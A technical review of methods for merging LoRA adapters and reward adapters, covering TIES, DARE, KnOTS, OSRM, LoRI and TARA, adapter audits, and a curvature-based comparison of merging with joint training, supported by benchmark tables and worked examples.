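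Like TIES, DARE needs no data and is applied after training. When DARE dropped 90% of the weight changes, the features in every layer kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to those of the original fine-tuned model. Omitting the rescaling step usually made performance worse, especially at high values of p. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that dropping weight changes at random is sufficient but not necessary to preserve performance. On this account, performance survives if the edits are random with respect to the product of each weight change and its gradient, which approximates that change's effect on the loss.

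A method can preserve a single model without reducing interference between several. Each thinned vector equals the original on average, so the sum of several also equals the plain sum on average. Changes of +0.06 and −0.05, for example, still sum to 0.01 on average. DARE makes it less likely that both changes survive in the same draw, but it adds noise. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation of each entry is three times the size of the original entry. Much of this noise cancels when a layer adds up thousands of entries, but the arithmetic gives little reason to expect DARE to help unless a step such as TIES follows it.

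### KnOTS

KnOTS, the method proposed in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, aligns adapters before merging them. For each layer, it places the complete updates side by side and computes one singular value decomposition:

[ΔW₁, ΔW₂, …, ΔWₙ] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ, …, Vₙᵀ]

The columns of U are output directions that all the adapters share, Σ holds their strengths, and Vᵢ describes how adapter i responds to inputs along each direction. KnOTS merges the Vᵢ matrices with an existing method such as TIES, then multiplies the result by UΣ. The method requires no data or special training.

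Each ΔWᵢ equals UΣVᵢᵀ exactly, so a weighted sum of the Vᵢ matrices gives the same update as a weighted sum of the adapters. KnOTS can therefore improve only on merges that are not simple sums. When it is used with TIES, two adapters conflict if they push the same output direction in opposite ways in response to the same input feature, rather than if they have opposite signs at a single weight.

The KnOTS paper reports gains of up to 4.3%. Jeong and colleagues tested six adapters on Llama-3-8B and found that adding KnOTS raised the TIES merge from 70.6% to 75.2% of the specialists' accuracy. Much of that improvement only recovered accuracy that TIES had lost, since plain task arithmetic reached 74.6%.

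*PGSB* (2026) criticises KnOTS for aligning only the output side of the updates and for decomposing full-size matrices, which loses part of LoRA's efficiency. The merged update also usually has a higher rank than the original adapters, so, as *Compress then Merge* (2026) points out, a developer who wants a single small adapter still has to truncate the merged update.

### Separating adapters before training

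If the developer controls training, each adapter can learn in a subspace that is less likely to affect the others. Zhang and Zhou's method, OSRM, tries to make B₂A₂h₁ small by choosing A₂ before training. To prepare the coding adapter, for example, it runs about 100 samples from each of the other domains through the base model and records the features at each layer. It finds the r directions in which these features vary least and uses them as the rows of A₂. If the other domains' features have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.01 along another, a rank-1 adapter starts with its row of A₂ along the second axis.

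Ideally, A₂ would then stay frozen, but this hurt the adapter's accuracy on its own task, so Zhang and Zhou use these directions only as a starting point and train A₂ as usual. Training changed A₂ by at most about 14%. On Llama-3-8B, the method raised the average score after merging with task arithmetic from 63.3 to 72.8, while the unmerged adapters scored 87.9 with ordinary LoRA and 88.8 with OSRM. With TIES it made almost no difference (53.0 against 52.7). In a test with RoBERTa-large and two other merging methods, the method helped only when the merge included more than five tasks.

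OSRM does not work on existing adapters. When Zhang and Zhou projected finished RoBERTa adapters onto the chosen directions, the adapters' average individual score fell from 88.1 to 35.1. The merged model scored 35.3 because the projection had already destroyed the adapters' skills, although Zhang and Zhou describe the merged performance as largely preserved.

Needing other domains' features is also awkward when the owners can't share data. Zhang and Zhou reduce this problem by averaging each domain's features, so a hospital and a bank would exchange one average vector per layer instead of records. The owners still have to know who will take part in the merge before they train.

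*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) requires less coordination. Each specialist keeps its own random matrix A frozen and trains only B. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 entries, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The specialists' updates are therefore nearly orthogonal too, and no owner needs data from another domain. One version of LoRI also trains only 10% of the entries in B.

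The table compares merges of four adapters on Llama-3-8B. The merges combine the adapters' updates by rank concatenation, and every entry of B is trained. The HumanEval figure is the share of Python problems solved in at least one of ten attempts. Safety is the share of harmful requests refused.

| | Language understanding | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA adapters | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
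| Merged LoRA | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| Separate LoRI adapters | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| Merged LoRI | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |

LoRI's benefit is almost entirely in code, where merged LoRA lost more than half of its score. On language understanding and GSM8K, merged LoRA did slightly better than merged LoRI. Zhang and colleagues also tested TIES and DARE on the LoRA adapters. Both methods more than doubled the merged HumanEval score but lowered the other three scores, and TIES reduced GSM8K to 24.0. These results are weak evidence of how TIES and DARE perform on complete updates, because Zhang and colleagues pruned the factors A and B separately.

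LoRI's orthogonality also leaves one source of interference. A random A responds about equally to inputs from every domain, including domains the adapter was never trained on, so B₂A₂h₁, the second adapter's output on an input from the first domain, can be large even when the two weight updates are orthogonal. OSRM targets this term directly, which is why it needs data.

### Weighting each direction separately

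Task arithmetic gives each adapter one coefficient, although an adapter of rank 16 contains 16 directions that may not be equally important. Jeong and colleagues describe two ways in which this can go wrong. A merge can lose directions altogether, which they call a loss of subspace coverage. They measure coverage by the effective rank, computed from the singular values σₖ:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ²/Σσⱼ²

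Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.38, because 90% of the squared size is in one direction. The other problem is anisotropy, where equally large changes in different directions can affect the loss by different amounts. For example, increasing one coefficient by 0.1 might raise the medical loss by 0.05, while a change of the same size in another direction might raise it by 0.001.

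Their method, TARA, gives every direction its own coefficient φ. One version uses the columns b and a of the original adapter factors:

W = W₀ + Σᵢ Σⱼ φᵢⱼ bᵢⱼaᵢⱼᵀ

TARA works on adapters that have already been trained, but it needs unlabelled inputs from every domain. It adjusts the merging coefficients for up to 500 steps to make the merged model's predictions more confident. One version first computes shared directions with a singular value decomposition, as KnOTS does. The developer can give some domains more weight, and the objective can put extra emphasis on the domain where the merged model is doing worst.

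On the six Llama-3-8B adapters, the version with shared directions kept 80.3% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 74.6% for task arithmetic. AdaMerging, an older method that also maximises confidence but does not weight directions individually, kept 78.7%. Most of the improvement over task arithmetic therefore seems to come from optimising on unlabelled data rather than from weighting directions individually.

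The average also hides large losses on individual tasks. TARA kept about 98% of the specialist's accuracy on two tasks and exceeded it on a third, but kept only 46.8% on MNLI, where task arithmetic kept 67.3%. On SNLI it kept 41.4%, or about 38% accuracy on a test with three possible answers. MNLI and SNLI both involve judging the same relationship between pairs of sentences, so similar tasks can still suffer from interference.

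| Method | When it applies | Data it needs | Source of interference it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | After training | None, or labelled pairs to tune λ | Opposite signs and dilution |
| DARE | After training | None | Changes to the same weights |
| KnOTS | After training | None | Misaligned output directions |
| OSRM | Before training | About 100 samples from each other domain | Responses to other domains' inputs |
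| LoRI | Before training | None from other domains | Overlapping subspaces |
| TARA | After training | Unlabelled inputs from each domain | Lost directions and uneven effects |

### A test with four public adapters

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public text-generation adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. The naive merge adds the four updates at full strength. The standard errors are about 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on HumanEval, which is scored here as the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

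| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Naive merge | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| TIES, keeping 50% of entries | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| DARE, dropping 50% of entries | 62.2 | 45.7 |

Halving the coefficients removed nearly all of the damage on GSM8K, and TIES was not clearly better. DARE was close to the naive merge, as expected from its arithmetic. With two adapters on a second base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, task arithmetic again stayed close to the base model and DARE again did worst.

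This experiment measures damage to the base model's abilities, not how much of each specialist's skill survives. No adapter clearly improved the GSM8K score by itself, and a merge with every coefficient set to zero would also have scored 70.7%. Most of the apparent interference between adapters on this test is harm that they do to the base model separately. Applied alone, the coding, mathematics, general and medical adapters changed the score by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. These changes add up to −10.6 points, almost exactly the naive merge's loss of 10.5.

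The size of an adapter's update was a poor guide to how much harm it did. The mathematics adapter's update had a total length of 16.6 and the general adapter's only 1.1, yet each lowered the GSM8K score by about the same amount.

A faulty adapter did more damage than any merging method could repair. Aharon and colleagues found one adapter that was listed for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3 as the base. Another had an update with a length of only 0.02, which was too small to have any effect. Replacing the coding and medical adapters with these two raised the naive merge's loss on GSM8K from 9.2 points (in a repeat of the original run) to 21.7. Nearly all of the increase came from the adapter with the wrong base. Adding that adapter to the original four raised the loss to 32.7 points. By comparison, making the four working adapters orthogonal before adding them gained only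 2 points over the naive merge.

Aharon and colleagues recommend checking that the declared base model matches exactly and that the update's length is above 1. Only 6 of the 80 public adapters they sampled from search results for two base models passed. Many of the others would work on the base they were trained for, so the low pass rate reflects mislabelled or loosely matched search results more than bad training. Reading the configuration file is still necessary because a quick behavioural test can miss a mismatch. On short prompts, an adapter with the wrong base changed the model's predictions no more than the sound adapters did.

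### What makes an adapter easy to merge

Some adapters retain their performance after merging much better than others. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) define an adapter's mergeability as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen sets of other adapters. In one experiment, they trained 639 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each of which corrected the base model's wrong answer to one factual question. They merged these adapters using KnOTS, and mergeability varied far more than chance would explain.

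The best predictor of whether a correction survived merging was the gap between the base model's probabilities for the right answer and for its most probable wrong answer. Corrections survived more often when this gap was small. The length of the update hardly mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Dilution would produce this pattern. If an adapter raises the right answer's relative score by 0.8 and averaging with three others reduces that to 0.2, the correction survives when the right answer started 0.1 behind but not when it started 0.5 behind.

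Their other experiment used 81 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Adapters were again more mergeable when the base model was already good at the task. The measure partly creates this relationship, because a merge that erased an adapter would still score well if the base model did. It would be fairer to measure the share of the adapter's gain over the base model that remains after merging. The factual questions avoid this problem, because the base model had answered all of them wrongly.

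The adapter itself seemed to matter more than its partners. Adapters that had survived every random merge remained accurate whether Rahamim and colleagues combined them with mergeable or unmergeable partners. But these were the most robust adapters in the collection, so the result may not hold for weaker ones. Training may also matter, as *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026) reports that merges were cleaner when training had produced less conflict between the gradients of different domains.

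Rahamim and colleagues use their finding to set merge coefficients. An adapter's coefficient rises with the base model's error rate on its task, through the formula

wᵢ = exp((1 − aᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((1 − aⱼ)/T)

where aᵢ is the base model's accuracy and T controls how much the coefficients differ. With base accuracies of 20% and 90% and T = 0.5, they come out at 0.80 and 0.20. In a trial with four tasks, this preserved more of the two weak tasks' skills and cost the two strong ones little or nothing. For reward adapters, a developer could use the general reward model's pairwise accuracy in each domain. That would favour domains whose preferences differ most from ordinary ones, which are also the domains where a plain average is likely to lose most.

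### What may differ for reward adapters

Published measurements of interference between reward adapters are hard to find. The closest work on adapters is by Zangooei and colleagues, who merged judges. Li and colleagues used TIES and DARE to merge fully fine-tuned text reward models with a vision model, but no method was best on both of their main tests. *Altair-Nidhogg* applies TIES and DARE to encoders that score answer options.

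One of the eight tasks in Zhang and Zhou's experiments, STS-B, resembles reward modelling because the model gives each pair of sentences a single similarity score. The metric is the correlation between these scores and human ratings. On RoBERTa-large, the separate adapter reached 91.9, while the merged model reached 75.1 with task arithmetic and only 25.8 with TIES. On Llama-3.2-1B, TIES did better, reaching 83.0 compared with 67.2 for task arithmetic. A model that outputs a single number can therefore lose most of its skill in a merge, and the better merging method can depend on the base model.

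Interference that shifts two answers' scores equally leaves their ranking unchanged, which gives a reward model one advantage over a text generator. Unequal shifts can reverse the ranking. Suppose the medical specialist scores the better of two answers 1.2 and the worse one 0.9. If the coding adapter adds 0.1 to the better answer's score and 0.5 to the worse one's, the scores become 1.3 and 1.4 and the ranking reverses. This happens whenever the unwanted change favours the worse answer by more than the specialist's margin. Pairs with small margins are therefore the easiest to reverse, and these are often the pairs for which a specialist is most needed.

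Reversed rankings are also harder to notice than errors in generated text, such as code that fails to run, because a wrong reward is still an ordinary number. The risk may be greater if conflicts are concentrated near the output, because a scoring head usually takes its features from the last layer. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) traces interference between text-generating adapters to the final layers.

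Merging can reverse a reward model's ranking even when the task vectors are orthogonal. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* gives an example with two small classifiers, which can be treated as reward models. Each multiplies an input x by a weight w₁, replaces negative results with 0 and multiplies by a second weight w₂. Model 1 has weights (1, 1), so it scores positive inputs above negative ones. Model 2 has weights (−1, 1) and does the opposite. If both models started from (0, 0), their task vectors are orthogonal. Adding the vectors gives (0, 2), which scores every input 0. Mixing them 60 to 40 gives (0.2, 1), which keeps model 1's order and reverses model 2's. For inputs of 1 and −2, model 2 gives scores of 0 and 2, but the merged model gives 0.2 and 0.

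Some of these methods would need changes to suit reward models. TARA minimises the uncertainty of predictions, but a single reward score has no measure of uncertainty. The nearest equivalent is the Bradley-Terry probability for a pair of answers. Margins of −2 and +2 are equally certain under this measure, so without labels the method could widen a wrong margin as readily as a right one. DARE's random noise could also do more harm when two answers have nearly equal scores.

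OSRM averages the feature vectors of medical answers, which captures what good and bad answers have in common but discards the differences a reward model uses to rank them. It would make more sense to record the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers in each medical pair, then initialise the coding adapter's A matrix in directions where these differences are small. This proposal follows from how rankings work, but it is untested.

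Net accuracy can hide much of the interference. Suppose the medical specialist ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the merged model reverses 60 of those but corrects 40 others. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, although 100 rankings have changed. A developer should therefore count the reversals in each direction and compare three models on the same pairs: the full-strength specialist, the specialist scaled by its merge coefficient, and the merged model. Reversals that appear when the specialist is scaled come from dilution, and a larger coefficient may undo them. Reversals that appear only after the other adapters are added require a method that separates the adapters, or leaving one of them out.

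## Merging specialists compared with training one model on all their data

For a developer who holds all the specialists' data, joint training looks safer than merging, because each update can take all the data into account, while a merge combines the results of separate training runs. Two studies of language-model judges compared joint training with merging and reached opposite results. Both studies combined two formats of judging, grading a single answer and choosing the better of two, rather than specialists from different domains.

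### Prometheus 2, where merging did better

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built an open judge for both formats, starting from a grading dataset of 20,000 instructions. Each instruction has five answers, one for every grade from 1 to 5, which makes 100,000 examples. The judge reads the answer, a reference answer and a scoring guide, then writes feedback and a grade. For the comparison format, the researchers formed all ten possible pairs from each set of five answers and had GPT-4 write feedback on each pair, which gave 200,000 examples.

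They trained one judge on each dataset and one on both, then merged the two single-dataset judges. They did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct and with the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, for which they used LoRA adapters of rank 256. In the table, the grading scores are average correlations with GPT-4's grades on three benchmarks, and the comparing scores are average percentage agreement with human choices on three others.

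| Training | Grading, 7B | Comparing, 7B | Grading, 8x7B | Comparing, 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Grading data only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Comparison data only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Merge | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Joint training made both models worse at grading than training on grading data alone, while the merge beat every other model in all four columns. The evidence for merging is strongest in grading. In comparisons, the 7B merge led joint training by only 0.4 points on average, and it was 5.4 points behind on one benchmark and 5.3 points ahead on another. One of the 7B merge's grading scores is 0.659 in this comparison but 0.617 in the paper's main results. With the lower figure, its average falls to 0.610, which is still the highest for that model.

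Kim and colleagues chose their merging method, DARE followed by a linear average, after testing six methods on the same benchmarks, which could inflate its scores. But a plain linear average of the 7B judges also beat joint training on two of the grading benchmarks (0.642 against 0.548 and 0.543 against 0.450) and matched it in comparisons (73.3 against 73.1).

Kim and colleagues tested whether the merge helped simply because averaging any two models cancels some of their errors. They merged judges that they had trained on the same format with different random seeds. Merging two grading judges lowered the grading score from 0.539 to 0.517, and merging two comparison judges lowered agreement from 72.6% to 72.2%. They therefore attribute the gain to combining the formats. They tentatively suggest that the two formats are similar enough for one set of weights to handle both, but different enough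 to interfere with each other during joint training.

A follow-up paper, *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), gives indirect support for merging. For simplicity, Pombal and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B judge jointly on the same two datasets. In a separate table, they report results for the original merged judge, which scored higher on all five measures, including by 6.6 points on one multilingual benchmark and 1.2 points on the English RewardBench. They don't make this comparison, and the two judges came from different training runs.

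### Counterfactual pairs, where joint training did better

In October 2026, Zangooei and colleagues reported the opposite result for LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B. Their judges only have to decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, so comparisons matter only as extra training material. They call their method counterfactual pairwise augmentation, or CPA, and it has four steps:

1. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. If the original explains how to pick a stranger's pocket, the new answer refuses.
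2. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the two answers in both orders. The pair stays in the dataset only if both verdicts agree with the original label.
3. Each pair becomes two training examples, one for each order, that ask which answer meets the criterion.
4. One adapter trains on the single answers and the pairs together.

For the merge, the researchers trained one adapter on the single answers and another on the pairs, with roughly 750 to 1,400 examples each, and interpolated their complete updates, with λ as the weight on the single-answer adapter. The table gives macro-F₁ on single answers, averaged over ten runs of each trained judge.

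| Criterion | Untrained | Single answers only | Pairs only | Merge, best λ | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool-call arguments | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
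| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Joint training had the highest score on all six criteria. The merge beat single-answer training on only two, and its 0.4-point lead on one of them, criminal content, was smaller than the variation between runs. The merge's average score rose with λ, from 81.3 at 0.25 to 83.4 at 0.5 and 86.6 at 0.75. Every criterion scored best at 0.75, the highest value tested. At λ = 1 the merge would be the single-answer adapter, which averaged 87.9.

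The pairs-only adapter's weakness on single answers explains much of this. It averaged 75.9 on them, barely above the untrained model, so even at λ = 0.75 a quarter of the merge's weight went to an adapter that had learned little about the tested task. Because the coefficients always summed to 1, the merge could add comparison training only by weakening the single-answer adapter. In Prometheus 2, by contrast, the benchmarks covered both formats, so each specialist had something to contribute.

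Zangooei and colleagues trained each adapter only once, so the ten runs measure variation only in the judge's output. Joint training beats the merge by 3.8 points on average, but by only 0.7 on AI-written text, a lead that another training run could plausibly reverse. The joint model also trained on about twice as many examples as the single-answer model, including new answers by DeepSeek. This could explain part of its lead over the single-answer model, but not its lead over the merge, which used the same data.

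### Why joint training is not a weighted average

Zangooei and colleagues offer a theory of when the two methods differ. It depends on curvature, which measures how quickly a loss rises as the weights move away from their best values in a given direction. Near its minimum θᵢ, each specialist's loss is approximately

Lᵢ(θ) = ½(θ − θᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(θ − θᵢ)

where Hᵢ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. This leaves out a constant, so the loss is zero at the specialist's own minimum. If a share w of the joint training data comes from the first specialist's dataset, joint training minimises wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂. At the minimum the two slopes cancel:

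wH₁(θ − θ₁) + (1 − w)H₂(θ − θ₂) = 0

Solving for θ gives a curvature-weighted average:

θ_joint = [wH₁ + (1 − w)H₂]⁻¹ [wH₁θ₁ + (1 − w)H₂θ₂]

If H₁ and H₂ are equal, they cancel, and the joint solution is wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂, an ordinary merge with λ = w. Otherwise, joint training balances the two specialists differently in each direction. Where the first loss rises steeply and the second is nearly flat, the joint model stays close to θ₁. A merge instead moves the same fraction of the way from one specialist to the other in every direction.

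Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). The first specialist's optimum is (1, 0), with curvature 10 along x and 1 along y, so the first task's loss is ½[10(x − 1)² + y²]. The second specialist's optimum is (0, 1), with the curvatures swapped.

| Model | Weights | First task's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (0, 0) | 5 |
| First specialist | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second specialist | (0, 1) | 5.5 |
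| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.375 |
| Full sum | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Joint training, w = 0.5 | (0.91, 0.91) | 0.45 |

By symmetry, the second task has the same loss as the first in each of the last three rows. Averaging undoes half of the first specialist's progress along the first weight, although the second task's loss hardly depends on that weight. Joint training keeps 91% of that progress.

### When adding is better than averaging

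In this example the full sum is almost as good as joint training, and much better than the average. The result depends on the ratio between the curvatures. If a is the curvature along a specialist's own direction and b is the curvature along the other's, the first task loses (a + b)/8 from averaging and b/2 from adding, so adding is better when a is more than three times b. With k specialists arranged the same way, a must be more than k + 1 times b.

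The best single coefficient for the scaled sum is a/[a + (k − 1)b]. With a = 10 and b = 1, this is 0.91 for two specialists, 0.77 for four and 0.53 for ten. Averaging would use 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. A plain average therefore shrinks the changes far too much when specialists changed different weights and are little affected by each other's changes.

Adding the specialists fails if both losses are steep in the same direction. Suppose the two tasks have optima at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The average, (0.5, 0.5), gives each task a loss of 1.375 and is the joint optimum, because the two tasks have equal curvatures. The sum, (1, 1), gives the first task a loss of 0.5 but the second a loss of 5. Adding also fails if the specialists learned the same thing. If both optima are at (1, 0), the average is also at (1, 0), while the sum overshoots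 to (2, 0), where the loss is as high as the starting model's.

A full sum should therefore work worst for specialists in closely related tasks. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023) tested such a case in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, using fully fine-tuned RoBERTa text encoders. They trained one model on film reviews, then trained four copies of it, each on a different set of reviews or opinions. Averaged over the five test sets, accuracy was 95.0% for joint training, 94.1% for the plain average and 91.8% for the full sum.

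Scale may also explain part of the disagreement between the two judge studies. The settings for the larger Prometheus 2 merge include a scaling factor of 1.95. If this multiplied an equal average of the two updates, each update had a coefficient of about 0.98, which is close to adding the two updates in full. The CPA merges had no such factor. But the smaller Prometheus 2 judge used an ordinary average and still beat joint training at grading, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

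### Averaging can cancel estimation errors

Curvature can't explain why a merge would ever beat single-answer training at judging single answers. Any step away from the single-answer optimum raises that loss. The second half of the theory therefore takes account of noise. An adapter trained on a limited sample ends up some distance from the weights that unlimited data would produce, and averaging two adapters can cancel part of these errors. If both adapters have error variance σ²/n from n examples, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the merge has variance

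[λ² + (1 − λ)² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ] σ²/n

With λ = 0.5, the variance falls by half if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), by only 10% at ρ = 0.8, and not at all at ρ = 1.

The benefit has to outweigh the cost of moving towards the other specialist. Zangooei and colleagues write this cost as ½(1 − λ)²b, where b is now the squared distance between the two ideal models, weighted by the single-answer loss's curvature. In the two-weight example b is 11, so averaging costs 1.375, as before. Balancing cost against benefit gives the best merge coefficient:

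λ* = (1 + κ)/(1 + 2κ), where κ = v(1 − ρ)/b

Here v measures how much the estimation noise raises the loss. If κ is 10, the noise dominates and λ* is 0.52, which is almost an equal average. λ* rises to 0.67 if κ is 1 and to 0.92 if κ is 0.1.

The formula implies that some merge beats single-answer training unless the errors are perfectly correlated or there is no noise. The λ sweep stopped at 0.75, so it doesn't contradict this. Under the same assumptions, a merge at 0.75 beats single-answer training only if κ is above 1/6. For smaller κ, the best merge is closer to the single-answer adapter and only slightly better than it, so testing λ = 0.9 would have been informative.

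This argument for merging is weaker when the adapters come from different domains. A medical and a coding dataset share few examples, so their errors may be nearly uncorrelated, which favours merging. But averaging out noise only helps if the two adapters estimate nearly the same weights. If the ideal medical and coding models are far apart, b is large and κ is small. The best λ is then close to 1 for medical answers and close to 0 for code, so no interpolation works well for both, although a scaled sum might.

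### How well the theory explains the disagreement

Zangooei and colleagues argue that merging suited Prometheus 2 because its two datasets were separate, which kept the correlation between errors low. Their own pairs came from the same items as the single answers, which should raise that correlation. They also argue that because the two answers in each pair differ only in whether they meet the criterion, the comparison loss should be steep in the directions that matter for the criterion and flat in others, such as style or length. Joint training can use that steepness without moving far from the single-answer optimum.

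The first part of this explanation conflicts with how Kim and colleagues built their data. Their two datasets share all 1,000 criteria, 20,000 instructions and 20,000 reference answers, and the comparison pairs consist of the same answers used to train the grading judge. Both studies therefore derived their comparisons from their grading data, but a CPA pair is meant to isolate one difference, whereas two answers with grades of 2 and 5 in Prometheus 2 could differ in many ways at once.

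According to the theory, joint training on the pooled 2n examples has variance σ²/2n, the same as an equal merge of two adapters with uncorrelated errors. Low error correlation can therefore explain why a merge outperforms a specialist, but by this argument the merge can at best match joint training.

The curvature argument makes the Prometheus 2 result even more puzzling. The joint optimum has the lowest possible weighted sum of the two losses, so no merge can have a lower loss in both formats. Yet the Prometheus 2 merges scored higher than joint training in both. The cause must be something the theory leaves out, such as incomplete training or a mismatch between the training loss and the benchmark scores. One possible cause is the data mixture. There were twice as many comparisons as grading examples, so joint training on all of them would give comparisons two thirds of the weight, while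 an equal merge gives them half. This would be consistent with the jointly trained judges' poor grading, but Kim and colleagues report no joint training run with a balanced mixture.

The theory also rests on several idealisations:

- Each loss is exactly quadratic, with the same curvature everywhere. Real curvature changes as the weights move.
- The update can have any rank. A LoRA adapter of fixed rank may be unable to reach the joint optimum, while the sum of two adapters can have twice the rank of either.
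- The curvature formula uses the ideal optimum for each dataset, not the weights that a short training run reaches.
- The noise formula assumes that the model's output changes linearly with its weights and that both adapters have equally large errors.

Zangooei and colleagues also infer from the gap between the scores that the two curvatures differ, instead of measuring the curvatures. Their experiment is good evidence that joint training can beat merging when the comparisons are built this way, but weaker evidence that curvature is the reason.

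### Using curvature in a merge

If ignoring curvature is what makes merging worse, a merge could include it. Daheim and colleagues had already derived a formula for this in 2023. They start from an exact result: the gap between a merge and the jointly trained model depends on how much the slope of each specialist's loss changes between the specialist and the joint model. They then use curvature to approximate this change. For a single direction, each specialist's change is multiplied by

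(h₀ + hᵢ)/(h₀ + h₁ + … + hₖ)

where hᵢ is the specialist's curvature and h₀ is the strength of a penalty that keeps fine-tuning close to the starting model. If h₀ is 1 and two specialists both have zero curvature, each change keeps its full size and the formula adds them. If both have curvature 9, each coefficient is 10/19, close to an average. If only the first has curvature 9, its change keeps its full size and the other specialist's change shrinks to a tenth. The formula therefore chooses between adding and averaging in each direction.

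Computing the full Hessian of a large model is impractical, so Daheim and colleagues approximate it with one number per weight, based on the squared gradient of the loss. In the sentiment experiment, this raised the average accuracy to 94.5%, compared with 94.1% for the plain average and 95.0% for joint training. A single coefficient reached 94.4%, but the researchers tuned it on the test data to give it the best possible chance. The main advantage of this approximation was that it needed no tuning.

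A separate curvature for each weight also doesn't capture how weights act together. If a loss depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, but their separate curvatures make both weights look equally sensitive. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) address this in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* by measuring curvature only within the few directions that the task vectors use, where a full matrix is small enough to compute. On eight image classification tasks, their method beat the other merging methods they tested at all three CLIP model sizes.

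Neither method has a published test on reward adapters, and the Bradley-Terry loss raises a problem. Its second derivative with respect to the margin between two answers is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at a margin of 2 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. A specialist that trained for longer and has wider margins could therefore appear to have almost no curvature, and the merge would give it little weight even if it ranked answers as accurately as the others.

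Another drawback is that storing one curvature value for each entry of the full matrix takes as much space as the matrix itself, which cancels the space saved by using a small adapter.

### When merging is the only option

Missing data, like privacy, can rule out joint training. An adapter downloaded from a public site often comes without its training data, and a developer may have deleted one customer's data before the next customer arrives. Earlier data are also routinely unavailable in LoRA-based continual learning, in which one model learns a series of tasks. *Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) replaces the single merge coefficient with curvature weights, and keeps a running total of the curvature from earlier tasks in place of their data. Owners who can't share examples could exchange curvature estimates instead, provided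 they compute them while they still have the data.

When data can't be pooled, merging can't be compared with joint training, so evidence has to come from experiments where pooling was possible. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained LoRA agents on Qwen3-8B to carry out tasks in simulated apps. One specialist trained on easy tasks, another on harder ones, and a third model on both. On 168 test tasks, the merges were statistically indistinguishable from the joint model, but so were the separate specialists. All the trained models completed only 12% to 16% of the tasks, compared with 6.6% for the base model. With so few successes, the experiment could not have detected a moderate advantage for either approach.

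A larger set of comparisons favours joint training. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports that, in its tests of option-scoring encoders, two jointly trained models kept 120% and 116% of the specialists' gains, while averaging kept 52% and TIES 64%. A developer who can pool the data should therefore train a joint model at least once, even if later updates will rely on merging. Comparing its score on each domain with the merged model's shows how much accuracy merging loses.

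## How much of each specialist's skill and of general accuracy survives a merge

To compare a merge with joint training, or one merging method with another, a developer has to measure what the merged model learned from each specialist and what it lost elsewhere. For a single domain, the usual measure is the gain kept:

gain kept = [Acc(merged) − Acc(general)] / [Acc(specialist) − Acc(general)]

The merged model, the specialist and the general model all answer the same test items from the specialist's domain. The result is 100% if the merged model matches the specialist, 0% if it matches the general model, and negative if it does worse than the general model. It can exceed 100% if the merged model gained useful skills from the other specialists.

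A merged model's raw accuracy doesn't show how much of a specialist's skill survived the merge. Suppose the merged model scores 80% on medical pairs and the specialist scores 81%. If the general model scores 60%, the merged model has kept 95% of the specialist's gain, but if the general model already scores 80%, it has kept none of that gain.

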